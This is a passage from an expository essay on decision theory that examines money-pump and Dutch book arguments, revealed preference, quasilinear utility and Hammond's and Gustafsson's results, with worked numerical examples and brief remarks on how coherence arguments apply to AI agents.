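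A pump that uses several goods needs a similar premise about the goods. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes a pump that is meant to work without backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and has a pint of each. A trader offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry for a small fee, her strawberry for chocolate, and her chocolate for vanilla. The premise is that each swap improves what she has, whatever she does about the other two, so she doesn't need to predict her own later choices. After all three swaps, she has a pint of each flavour again but less money.

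As Dougherty acknowledges, the reasoning works only if Jones ranks any two flavours the same way whatever else is in her freezer. Someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but transitive once she holds two or more cannot be pumped this way. Dougherty finds such preferences irrational too, but sees no way to extend the argument to them. The deluxe pump therefore avoids backward induction but has to assume separability.

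### Money that is the same everywhere

Theorists sometimes build this independence into the definition of money. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a post that derives as much of decision theory as it can from exploitation arguments, requires that more money is better, that an agent will pay something for any strict preference, and that enough money can outweigh any preference. It also requires that adding the same sum to every option never changes which one the agent chooses.

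The condition about adding the same sum makes the million-dollar pump automatic, since a cycle at one level of wealth is then a cycle at every level, with the same fees. Now suppose that an agent has a complete and transitive ranking, and that for every good g there is an amount of money v(g) that is exactly as good as having g and no money. If we add £x to both sides, the condition implies that g with £x is exactly as good as v(g) + x pounds with no goods. The agent therefore ranks every combination of a good and some money by v(g) + x, which economists call quasilinear utility.

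The post's own proof that preferences must be transitive doesn't require money to be additive. It needs only a fee small enough for the agent to accept, as in the Upfront Money Pump. The stronger properties of money matter later, when the author prices bets.

The author defends the list by treating money as an imaginary addition to the agent's world, and proves that any ranking of the original options can be extended to options that include such money. The proof allows infinitely large and infinitely small sums, and the author notes that it would fail if all amounts had to be real numbers. Imaginary money may be acceptable in a theory of what rationality requires, but it doesn't help predict what a system will do with real money, electricity or computing time, whose value to the system may well vary from day to day.

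### What a record of purchases can reveal

Economists usually have to infer preferences from what people buy. Suppose a shopper buys one loaf and two pieces of cheese when bread costs £1 and cheese £2. Later, with bread at £2 and cheese at £1, she buys two loaves and one piece of cheese. Each time she spends £5, although the other basket would have cost £4. If more is always better, her first choice reveals that she strictly prefers the first basket, and her second choice reveals the opposite. A trader who sold her the basket she chose and bought the other at the same prices would make £1 each time and, after both rounds, have the same stock as before.

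The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function on which more is better if and only if it contains no cycle like this, meaning a cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict step. A purchased basket is revealed preferred to any basket that cost no more at the time, and strictly so if the other basket cost less. The theorem needs the condition that more is better because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything.

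Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give an equivalent condition in terms of numbers. Write xₜ for the basket bought on occasion t and pₜ for the prices, so that pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more basket s would have cost on occasion t. There must be a utility uₜ for each basket and a positive number λₜ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions,

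uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The number λₜ acts as the value of an extra pound on occasion t. The inequality then means that switching to basket s would not have added more utility than the extra money was worth. Given such numbers, we can construct a utility function that fits the purchases by assigning each basket x the lowest value of uₜ + λₜ × pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all occasions t.

For a shopper with quasilinear utility, a pound is worth the same on every occasion, so every λₜ is 1. When we add the inequalities around any cycle of occasions, the utilities cancel, so the extra costs must total zero or more, a condition economists call cyclical monotonicity. If it fails, the shopper could have bought the same baskets for less in total by buying them on different occasions. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, call any such failure a money pump and state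 that a record is free of them exactly when some quasilinear utility function fits it.

If λₜ varies, adding the inequalities restricts only a weighted total, in which some pounds count for more than others, so the unweighted total can be negative without any inconsistency.

### A buyer with more money the second time

Sam buys 1 unit of a good at £1. Later, when he is richer, he buys 2 units at £2 each. His purchases reveal no cycle. The second reveals that he prefers two units to one, and the first doesn't conflict with that, because two units would have cost more than he spent.

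A trader could still gain £1 by reversing the purchases:

| | Sells to Sam | Buys on the market | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | 1 unit for £1 | 2 units for £2 | −£1 |
| Second occasion | 2 units for £4 | 1 unit for £2 | +£2 |

The trader ends with the stock he started with and £1 more. No quasilinear utility function fits Sam, because the second unit would have to be worth at most £1 to him on the first occasion and at least £2 on the second.

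But suppose Sam has £2 on the first occasion and £8 on the second, and ranks his options by q × m, where q is the number of units he buys and m is the money he keeps for other things. He does best by spending half his money each time, which gives exactly these purchases. If he had bought two units first and one later, he would have paid £4 for the three units instead of £5, but he would have had nothing left for anything else on the first occasion. q × m would have fallen from 1 to 0 on the first occasion and from 8 to 6 on the second.

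The trader makes the pound by buying a unit at £1 and selling it at £2, which shows only that Sam's demand depends on his income. Sam's ranking is additive, since log q + log m gives the same order, as it did for the gardener's plots. But cyclical monotonicity also requires the money term to be proportional to the number of pounds, and on Sam's logarithmic scale an extra pound is worth four times as much when he has £1 left as when he has £4.

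Lanier and colleagues make a similar point with a two-good example, in which people may buy more of something at a festive time of year even though it costs more then. They also prove that the most a trader could extract from a record of purchases equals the smallest amount by which the buyer falls short of maximizing some quasilinear utility. For Sam, that amount is £1. Calling this amount a measure of irrationality assumes that a rational buyer would have quasilinear utility.

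Purchases also satisfy cyclical monotonicity exactly when they could come from someone who spreads one budget over all the occasions and maximizes a sum of utilities, using the same utility function each time. Sam fails this test too because he can't spend his later income early, and the festive shopper fails it because the goods are worth more to her on some dates than on others.

To detect a failure to maximize any utility function at all, one can count only the pumps in which the trader never loses money in any round. These match Afriat's revealed cycles. The shopper who bought more of whatever was more expensive can be pumped this way, but Sam can't, because the trader must first spend a pound. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured how much money a trader could extract through violations of the revealed preference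 axioms in household food purchases. They found many violations, but most of the sums were small, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

Economists often have good reason to assume quasilinear utility anyway. Brown and Calsamiglia, in *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis*, give conditions under which it fits a record of purchases. When they hold, consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay, is a valid measure of buyers' welfare. Quasilinear utility is a reasonable approximation for buying a cup of coffee, which hardly changes anyone's wealth, but a poor one for buying a house.

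### Money as a measuring stick

Some writers on AI safety argue that coherence theorems need a resource such as money to serve as a measuring stick of utility. Without one, they say, the theorems would rule out no behaviour, because any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. Suppose an agent pays a total of $3 to trade one pizza topping for another until it is back to the first. Its behaviour can't fit any utility function over toppings and money on which more money is better. This argument assumes that amounts of money add up across decisions and that more money is better if nothing else changes.

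A third property of a good measuring stick is that its length stays the same wherever one lays it down. Money lacks this property for most people, but agents can avoid every pump without money having it. Suppose Kit values an anchovy pizza at 0, a pepperoni pizza at 1 and a mushroom pizza at 2, and his score is the pizza's value plus the square root of the pounds he has left. With £9 and an anchovy pizza, he scores 3, so he would pay up to £5 to upgrade to pepperoni, since 1 + √4 = 3. With £9 and a pepperoni pizza, he would also pay up to £5 to upgrade to mushroom. But with £9 and an anchovy pizza, he would pay only up to £8 to go straight to mushroom, since 2 + √1 = 3. If he goes in two steps, he pays at most £5 and then £3, because after the first step he has only £4.

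The pounds Kit spends add up, but the amounts he would pay for each upgrade on its own don't, since he would pay £5 for either one and only £8 for both. A trader can't exploit the difference because Kit, like Tom with his bread and cheese, never accepts a trade that leaves him with something he likes less. Anyone who used pounds to measure how strongly Kit prefers one topping to another would get different answers depending on how much money he had.

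An observer can also mistake a sensible series of trades for a money pump. Leo pawns his guitar for £50 to pay the rent, and buys it back for £60 after payday. He ends up with the same guitar and £10 less, as he would if he had been pumped. But he needed £50 before payday more than he needed £60 after it, because without it he would have missed the rent. Likewise, an AI agent that uses up computing credits an hour before they expire may lose nothing of value, even if an observer counting credits records a loss.

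One could treat pounds before payday and pounds after payday as two different resources. Leo's trades then no longer look wasteful, since he gave up some of one to get some of the other. But an observer can no longer add up his gains and losses without knowing how much of one resource he would give up for the other, and that depends on the preferences the observer was trying to infer. If every situation had its own resource, no series of trades would ever count as a loss.

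*Money-Pump Arguments* limits such redescription. An agent might claim to prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A", and so refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it does in this case. Leo passes this test easily, since anyone may reasonably care whether the rent gets paid on time. The rule is harder to apply to an AI system, because one would first have to know which differences between situations the system can reasonably care about. Even the choice of resource is uncertain. There is good reason to expect many capable systems to want more money and energy, since both are useful for a very wide range of goals, but a given system may not value each additional unit equally, or at all.

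## Do Dutch books assume that the values of bets add up?

The Dutch book argument for the addition rule of probability assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. An agent can violate this assumption and still maximize expected utility. The addition rule says that if two things can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Dutch book arguments try to show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens.

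### Three bets on a horse race

Skyrms, in *Coherence*, explains the argument with a bookmaker who trades in gold. With pounds instead of gold, and different prices, the example goes like this. Vera will buy or sell any bet at what she considers its fair price, which is the prize times her degree of belief that the bet will win. She gives Stewball a 20% chance of winning a race and Molly a 30% chance, but gives a 60% chance to one or the other of them winning. A customer makes three trades with her, all for bets that pay £100:

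| Vera's trade | Price | If Stewball wins | If Molly wins | If another horse wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a bet on Stewball | +£20 | −£100 | £0 | £0 |
| Sells a bet on Molly | +£30 | £0 | −£100 | £0 |
| Buys a bet on either | −£60 | +£100 | +£100 | £0 |
| Total | −£10 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Vera loses £10 whichever horse wins. If she put the chance that one or the other of the two horses wins at 40%, the customer would reverse all three trades. She would then pay £50 for the two separate bets, get £40 for the third, and lose £10 again. She avoids a sure loss only if she prices the third bet at £50.

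A single bet is enough to exploit a violation of any of the other basic rules of probability. If Vera were 90% confident of something certain, she would accept £90 for a bet that must pay £100. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved the Dutch book theorem, which covers all the rules. It states that if an agent's prices break any of them, some set of bets at those prices is sure to lose money. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices is sure to lose money. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument needs both results, because a danger that everyone faces is no reason to change one's beliefs.

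Hájek also noticed that the theorem works in reverse. If Vera buys the two separate bets for £50 and sells the third for £60, she gains £10 whatever happens. Breaking the rules therefore exposes her to good books as well as Dutch books, so one could equally argue that she ought to break them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes Hájek's repair, which is to assume that agents accept bets at prices they consider fair or better. Carl, who gives the three bets chances of 20%, 30% and 50%, would then buy the first two for £15 and £25 and sell the third for £50, and he too would gain £10 for certain. Good books are now open to everyone, but only people who break the rules will accept every bet in a Dutch book. The repair removes the symmetry between the two arguments, but it still assumes that bets that are acceptable individually are acceptable together.

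### Where the argument adds

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, isolates the step. Write V for the value Vera puts on a bet or a set of bets. The argument needs two equalities:

V(Stewball) + V(Molly) = V(both bets together) = V(either horse).

The second equality is hard to dispute. The two horses can't both win, so holding both bets pays exactly what a single bet that one or the other will win pays. The first equality is the package principle, which the facts about the race don't guarantee.

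Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986. Vera could value the two separate bets together at £60, the same as the single bet on either horse, and still price them at £20 and £30 when she considers each alone. Once she had sold the bet on Stewball for £20, she would ask £40 for the bet on Molly. She would value the same thing equally however the customer described it, and the customer couldn't make his £10. Schick objected to the money pump for transitivity on the same grounds. The Upfront Money Pump avoids his objection by taking a single payment, but a Dutch book for the addition rule needs several bets.

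Patrick Maher made the objection in 1993. Suppose someone has 60 cents and needs $1 for the bus home. She may sensibly pay all 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, since otherwise she will certainly have to walk. She would pay as much for the same bet on tails. If her prices were her degrees of belief, she would be 60% confident of each. But she would never pay $1.20 for both bets, which together pay exactly $1.

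Bets can also interfere with each other for reasons unrelated to money. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour lowers his confidence that she is in a good mood. He adds that one can't just exclude such cases from the argument, because an agent might violate the probability axioms only in those cases. Infinitely many bets raise a further difficulty, which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne illustrate with an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as many pieces as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all, she is expelled.

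### A cautious buyer and a coin

Mia has £100, thinks heads and tails equally likely, and maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. The most she will pay for a bet that pays £100 on heads is the price x at which buying it leaves her expected utility unchanged:

½ log(200 − x) + ½ log(100 − x) = log 100.

This means (200 − x)(100 − x) = 10,000, so x is about £38.20. She will pay the same for a £100 bet on tails. The two prices add up to about £76.40, but the two bets together pay £100 however the coin lands, so together they are worth exactly £100 to her.

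| | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails |
|---|---|---|
| No bets | £100 | £100 |
| Heads bet, bought for £38.20 | £161.80 | £61.80 |
| Tails bet as well, for £61.80 | £100 | £100 |

Once she has bought the first bet at her top price, she will pay £61.80 for the second, because it now works as insurance, paying out exactly when she would otherwise be poor.

The theorem assumes that an agent has a single price at which she will both buy and sell a bet, and Mia doesn't have one. She would pay £38.20 for either bet, but she wants at least £61.80 to sell either one by itself and at least £100 to sell both. A bookmaker who read her buying prices as degrees of belief would conclude that she is 38.2% confident of heads and 38.2% confident of tails. According to the theorem, he could then buy both bets from her for £76.40 and collect £100, but she won't sell him both for less than £100.

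Nobody can make a Dutch book against Mia, and she satisfies every axiom of expected utility. Her expected utility is a sum over the two states but not over bets, because the logarithm applies to her total wealth in each state, including everything she wins or loses there. An expected utility maximizer satisfies the package principle for bets of every size only if her utility is linear in money, as quasilinear utility is.

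### Smaller stakes

De Finetti's response to such cases was to limit the stakes. Over small amounts of money, a smooth utility function is nearly a straight line, and Mia's prices then nearly add up:

| Prize | Her price for one bet | Two such prices | Shortfall from the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £38.20 | £76.39 | 23.6% |
| £10 | £4.875 | £9.75 | 2.5% |
| £1 | £0.49875 | £0.9975 | 0.25% |

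This is a good reply for agents like Mia. With £1 prizes, Vera's Dutch book would cost her 10p, which is forty times the gap that caution produces in Mia's prices. Small bets can therefore distinguish an agent with strange beliefs from one who dislikes risk.

Making the bets small doesn't help with the bus passenger, for whom the last few cents of the fare matter more than any others. People may also not bother with tiny bets, as Frank Ramsey observed, and a loss of 10p gives an agent little reason to change. To make the loss serious, the customer would have to repeat the book many times, and Vera's odds would have to stay inconsistent as she got poorer. The million-dollar money pump similarly needed the agent's preferences to stay cyclic as the losses grew.

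Making the stakes small also fails to make the values of bets add up for Ellsberg's chooser, who prefers bets with known chances and doesn't know how the urn's 60 black and yellow balls divide between the two colours. Suppose that her utility is linear in money, and that she gives black and yellow a weight of 1/6 each but "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3. She will pay about $16.67 for a $100 bet on black and the same for one on yellow, but about $66.67 for the pair. Since her utility is linear, this difference comes entirely from her weights. With $1 prizes, every price is a hundredth as large, so the pair is still worth twice the sum of its parts.

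### Bets paid in units of utility

A more thorough remedy is to pay bets in utility. Consider a bet that multiplies Mia's £100 by √2 if the coin lands heads and divides it by √2 if the coin lands tails. Because her utility is logarithmic, she would gain as much utility from heads as she would lose from tails, so she finds the bet exactly fair. She finds the reverse bet fair too, and the two together leave her with £100 either way, so the value she places on the pair is the sum of the values she places on each bet.

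Skyrms distinguishes two ways of combining bets. The physical aggregate of two bets pays out both prizes. The mathematical aggregate pays, in each state, a prize whose utility is the sum of the two prizes' utilities. He says that only the mathematical aggregate matters for the argument. He compares the critics' examples to the fact that a quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid, which is no objection to arithmetic.

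His proof that values add up in the second sense has two premises:

1. A bet that pays the same utility in every state is worth that utility.
2. Replacing the bets in a mathematical aggregate with others of equal value doesn't change what the aggregate is worth.

Suppose each of Vera's bets pays one unit of utility if it wins, and she values the bet on Stewball at 0.2 and the bet on Molly at 0.3. By the second premise, the two bets together are worth as much as a guaranteed 0.2 and a guaranteed 0.3 together. Those guaranteed amounts add up to a guaranteed 0.5, which is worth 0.5 by the first premise. The two bets together are the same as a bet that one of the two horses wins, so she can't value that bet at 0.6.

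Hájek worries that this makes the Dutch book unnecessary. Theorists usually define utility with a representation theorem such as Ramsey's or Savage's, and anyone who accepts its axioms has already accepted that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. One could avoid this problem by measuring utility with lotteries whose chances are known, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and then using the bets to study beliefs about everything else. This isn't circular, because the measurement uses only known chances.

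Ellsberg's chooser rejects the second premise. She values the bets on black and yellow at 1/6 each, so replacing them with certain amounts of equal value gives 1/3, but she values the two bets together at 2/3. Skyrms finds it hard to see how anyone could attack this premise, since payoffs in utility can't interact within a state except by addition. But the chooser values the pair more because its chance of winning is known, not because its payoffs interact within a state.

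For people who doubt the second premise, Skyrms has another argument, adapted from Howard Raiffa. It can be applied to an urn that holds only black and yellow balls. Suppose someone values a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally, at w, where winning is worth 1. She flips a fair coin to decide which bet to take. Whatever colour the ball is, she has an even chance of winning, so the arrangement is worth ½. But however the coin lands, she holds a bet worth w, so the arrangement is also worth w. Therefore w = ½. Someone who values each bet at less than ½ has to reject the second calculation and hold that a coin flip between two equally good bets can be better than either, which violates lottery independence.

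So bets paid in utility make the argument valid, but it then relies on an independence condition instead of the package principle. Armendt grants that a critic can trace the assumption back to Savage's sure-thing principle or to Richard Jeffrey's impartiality axiom, of which Jeffrey wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it". Skyrms also accepts that critics can question the axioms of the representation theorems. The three-bet book therefore supports the addition rule only as strongly as other arguments support independence.

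### Valuing one thing in two ways

Armendt and Skyrms follow Ramsey in treating the certain loss as a dramatic illustration of an inconsistency. On this reading, Vera's fault is that she gives the same thing two values, which Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency. She has this fault even if she refuses to bet or never meets a cunning customer.

The accusation is fair only if valuing the bets separately at £20 and £30 commits her to valuing the pair at £50. Armendt admits this, but replies that the usual reasons for denying that commitment are also reasons to reject an assumption built into the betting model from the start, that an agent's odds don't depend on the stakes. If a double loss is more than twice as bad for someone as a single loss, her odds should already change when a single bet doubles in size. Mia, for example, pays 49.9% of the prize for a £1 bet and 38.2% for a £100 bet,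 although she is 50% confident of heads both times.

Armendt acknowledges that this reply covers only agents who value a pair of bets at less than the sum of its parts. He thinks it is harder to find plausible cases of agents who value a pair at more than the sum, though he mentions someone who overpays for broad insurance. Mia is such a case, and so is Ellsberg's chooser, whose odds are the same at every stake. The reply therefore fails for Ellsberg's chooser, and many people choose as she does. Armendt could still say that the betting model illustrates belief well enough in ordinary cases, but that is much weaker than claiming that rationality requires the addition rule.

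One example does show an agent valuing a single bet in two ways without combining any bets. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Cináed, who is 60% confident that it will rain and 40% confident that it won't. When he also considers the wind, he gives 20% each to rain with wind and rain without wind, and 30% each to the two dry possibilities. He must choose between a bet that gains £6 if it rains and loses £4 if it doesn't, and a bet that gains £6 if it doesn't rain and loses £4 if it does. Using his first two figures, he expects to gain £2 from the rain bet and nothing from the other. Using the four finer figures, he expects the reverse.

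Brian Hedden thinks cases like this show that the beliefs are irrational, while Pettigrew thinks one could instead say that expected utility permits either choice. Hedden's view seems better, because mentioning the wind shouldn't change which bet on rain to take. The example doesn't use the package principle, but it assumes that Cináed averages over states. Pettigrew also grants, as an idealization, that utility is linear in money or some other quantity.

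### Why the argument for updating is different

A further Dutch book concerns how beliefs should change. The standard rule, conditionalization, is that after learning something, one's new degree of belief in a claim should equal one's old degree of belief in it on the condition that what one learned is true. Suppose Una thinks there is a 50% chance that tonight's forecast will predict rain, and an 80% chance of rain tomorrow if it does. But she has a rule of moving only to 60% when she hears such a forecast. David Lewis found a way to exploit anyone with a rule like this. Today a customer sells Una three bets at her own prices:

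- £100 if the forecast predicts rain and it rains, for £40
- £80 if the forecast doesn't predict rain, for £40
- £20 if the forecast predicts rain, for £10

She has paid £90, and she loses £10 whatever the forecast is. If it doesn't predict rain, she gets £80. If it does, she gets £20, and the customer buys the first bet back for £60, her new price.

Maher, developing an idea of Isaac Levi's, objected that Una would foresee this and refuse to bet. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replies that refusing today doesn't stop the customer from offering bets later. If the forecast predicts rain, he will still offer her £60 for a £100 bet on rain, and by her own rule she will find that fair. By her current probabilities, that bet would then be worth £80, so she has a one-half chance of an expected £20 loss. Refusing today therefore has an expected cost of £10, the same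 as the certain loss. If the customer adds a small bonus to each trade, Una will knowingly choose the certain loss, because it involves more trades and so more bonuses.

This reasoning doesn't use the package principle, because Una compares whole plans instead of adding separate prices. But she averages amounts of money, so the stakes must be small or the payoffs must be in utility.

Maher answered that accepting a certain loss is irrational only if the choice is dominated. Una's choice today isn't dominated, because refusing would lose her £40 instead of £10 if the forecast predicts rain and it rains. But if she can also choose her updating rule, then her rule and today's trades together are a dominated strategy, since conditionalizing and never betting would leave her £10 better off in every case. The argument therefore succeeds against an agent that can choose its updating rule in advance.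 Skyrms adds that it doesn't show that everyone must have such a rule, or that avoiding Dutch books is worth any sacrifice.

The argument can't replace the three bets on the horse race, because Una's degrees of belief today already obey the addition rule. Schwarz notes in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* that Skyrms's reasoning doesn't extend to that rule. Vera's opinions don't change between offers, so refusing to bet now doesn't expose her to a later trade that looks bad to her today.

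Schwarz proposes a different repair. Vera could have a counterpart with the same beliefs who cares only about the money from whichever trade she is currently making. The counterpart accepts all three bets and loses £10. Schwarz argues that her desires are odd but not irrational, so the fault must be in her beliefs, which Vera shares. He admits to being uneasy about the premise that the counterpart's choices are irrational. His unease is justified, because the £10 loss is the total of her three trades, and by stipulation she doesn't care about the total.

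## Do the money pumps for completeness and independence assume that past options do not matter?

Both money pumps assume that past options do not matter. An agent that sticks to its plans, or refuses anything worse than what it has already turned down, can violate lottery independence or completeness without paying for something it could have kept for free.

The money pumps for completeness and independence assume decision-tree separability. A decision tree sets out, in order, the choices and chance events an agent may meet. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines separability as the principle that the parts of the tree an agent can no longer reach make no difference to which options are rational now. The pump against cyclic preferences also uses this principle, but more depends on it in the pumps for completeness and independence, because lottery independence turns a ranking of lotteries into a ranking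 by averages, and Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity and for the full independence axiom assume completeness.

### A pump for lottery independence

Iris prefers $1 million for certain to a coin flip for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Gustafsson uses these preferences, a simple variant of Allais's, to introduce the independence axiom.

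These preferences violate lottery independence. A 2/3 chance of $1 million is a 2/3 chance of getting her first option, and a 1/3 chance of $3 million is a 2/3 chance of getting the coin flip, with nothing otherwise in both cases. Adding the same 1/3 chance of nothing to both options has reversed her preference.

Suppose Iris holds a ticket that depends on a die. If the die shows 1 to 4, she gets the coin flip for $3 million, and if it shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing. A trader tells her in advance about two offers:

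1. Before the roll, she can pay $100, and the trader will go away.
2. If she refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, she can swap the coin flip for $1 million.

Iris works backwards. She would swap at the second offer because she prefers $1 million to the coin flip, so refusing the first offer amounts to taking a 2/3 chance of $1 million. Paying the fee gives her a 1/3 chance of $3 million, less $100. She prefers that, so she pays.

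| | Die 1–4, heads | Die 1–4, tails | Die 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | $2,999,900 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Refuse, then swap | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Refuse both offers | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

Iris would have been $100 better off refusing both offers than paying, however the die and the coin landed. The trader charges her only once, so the argument doesn't add up payments. It uses the same premises as the pump against cyclic preferences, applied to lotteries. Iris must stay rational and believe that she will. She must not knowingly pay for what she could keep for free. If she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it when it comes with some small fee. Decision-tree separability must hold. The pump must also be possible, and preferences that force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation must count as irrational in all of them.

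The argument assumes separability at the second offer, where it requires Iris to choose as if she had never faced the earlier 1/3 risk of getting nothing. She prefers $1 million to the coin flip when those are the only two options she has ever faced. But when the trader makes the second offer, she has just come through that risk, and it was her reason for wanting the larger prize.

### What expected utility needs in addition

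This pump catches only agents who reverse a preference, as Iris does. Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that the versions of independence differ in how far they support expected utility and in what it takes to defend them. The weakest version forbids reversals. Expected utility needs a stronger version, which requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

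An agent who ranks lotteries by their worst prize shows the difference. He prefers £100 to £50. If each comes with the same risk of getting nothing, he becomes indifferent, because the worst prize is now nothing in both cases. He never reverses a preference, so Iris's pump doesn't work on him.

To reach such agents, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle: making one prize in a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between a chance of A and an equal chance of B. The argument turns this into a reversal:

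1. Attach a fee to A that is small enough for the agent still to prefer the result, A⁻, to B.
2. By dominance, the chance of A⁻ is worse than the chance of A.
3. The chance of A is exactly as good as the chance of B, so by transitivity the chance of A⁻ is worse than the chance of B.

The agent now prefers A⁻ to B but prefers a chance of B to an equal chance of A⁻, so Iris's pump applies. The agent who looks only at the worst prize avoids the pump by violating dominance. He is indifferent to losing a pound from the £100 prize because his worst prize is still nothing.

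The usual statement of lottery independence also requires that someone indifferent between two lotteries stay indifferent when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Gustafsson's argument for this requirement needs one further premise, that a fee always makes an option worse. Exploiting people who choose as in Allais's and Ellsberg's examples takes a separate pump, in which a chance event decides which of their two choices they will face. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) argues that, under very general conditions, any agent who cares whether the chances are known can be money-pumped.

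### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved a more general result in 1988, about agents who face decision trees of every shape. He assumed dynamic consistency, which means that an agent carries out the plans it makes. He also assumed consequentialism, which means that only the outcomes still possible matter to a choice, and not the shape of the tree leading to them. This is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Together, the two assumptions imply lottery independence.

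The core of the proof is short. Suppose an agent chooses A over B when someone simply offers the two.

1. Put the same choice behind a roll of the die, so that the agent faces it on 1 to 4 and gets C on 5 or 6. After a roll of 1 to 4, the agent has the same two options as before. By consequentialism it chooses A.
2. By dynamic consistency, the agent's plan before the roll was already to choose A.
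3. That plan gives a 2/3 chance of A and otherwise C. Planning to choose B would have given a 2/3 chance of B and otherwise C. Since the shape of the tree doesn't matter, the agent must also choose the first of these lotteries over the second when someone offers them outright.

The same assumptions imply more than independence. Hammond later proved that preferences meet a condition he calls prerationality exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. So an agent with incomplete preferences also violates prerationality.

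These arguments don't establish the Archimedean condition. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* extends the 1988 work to events that have zero probability in the ordinary theory. Independence still follows when some probabilities are infinitely small, but with further assumptions the agent then maximizes a lexicographic expected utility, which gives some considerations strict priority over others. Such preferences cannot in general be represented by assigning each lottery a single real number.

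Whether the assumptions hold in every tree also matters. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and an agent receives a for two heads, b for heads then tails, c for tails then heads, and d for two tails. The agent ranks these lists of positive payments by a × b + c × d. If it sees the first coin before choosing, it satisfies decision-tree separability, because after heads it ranks its options by a × b, whatever c and d would have been, and after tails by c × d.

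Suppose the agent instead learns whether the two coins match. If they don't, only b and c can still occur. If a pays £1 and d pays £3, an extra pound on c adds three times as much to the score as an extra pound on b. If a pays £3 and d pays £1, the extra pound on b adds more. So the agent's choice depends on payments it can no longer receive.

A single tree therefore allows many rankings that aren't sums. Additivity comes from applying separability to several trees that group the states differently, so that a group in one tree partly overlaps a group in another. Terence Gorman, another economist, proved in 1968 that when overlapping groups of coordinates are all separable, the ranking must be additive over the pieces formed by the overlaps, given continuity and some conditions on which coordinates matter. As a principle of rationality, decision-tree separability covers every possible tree.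 An agent that always learns things in the same order meets only some of these trees, so the losses it actually risks give it less reason to have an additive ranking.

### Pumping a gap in the preferences

Completeness says that an agent who doesn't prefer either of two options is indifferent between them. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, where the agent ranks neither option at least as high as the other. The two have to differ in practice, since relabelling all of an expected utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps wouldn't make it any easier to exploit.

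An agent's response to a small cost can distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Suppose Omar owns a violin and can't say whether he would rather have a certain telescope. If he were indifferent, attaching a £10 cost to either one would make him prefer the other. Instead, he prefers the violin to the violin less £10, but has no preference between either of these and the telescope.

A trader offers Omar the telescope for his violin. If Omar accepts, the trader will offer the violin back for the telescope and £10. Omar has no preference against either swap, but if he makes both, he has paid £10 for the violin he started with. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

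Omar doesn't have to make both swaps, though. He may keep the telescope, in which case the trader has only exchanged one item for another. Gustafsson therefore uses this pump to derive a rule of caution rather than resting his case on it. Making both swaps is irrational as a sequence, so at least one of them must be irrational. By decision-tree separability, it isn't the later one, because Omar's only options by then are the telescope and the violin less £10, and he prefers neither to the other. So the earlier swap must be irrational. Whether it is irrational can't depend on what Omar does later, so he should refuse it even if he would have kept the telescope.

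The general rule is not to turn down an option if that would leave one choosing between a worse version of it and something one doesn't prefer to it. If Omar is cautious, he is safe from the first trader, but not from one who uses the Precaution Money Pump. Omar again starts with the violin, and the trader announces four offers, which she will stop making once he accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses, he may end up with | His choice |
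|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violin less £10 | violin less £20, or telescope | accept, as a precaution |
| 2 | violin less £20 | telescope | either |
| 3 | telescope | violin, or telescope less £10 | accept, as a precaution |
| 4 | telescope less £10 | violin | either |

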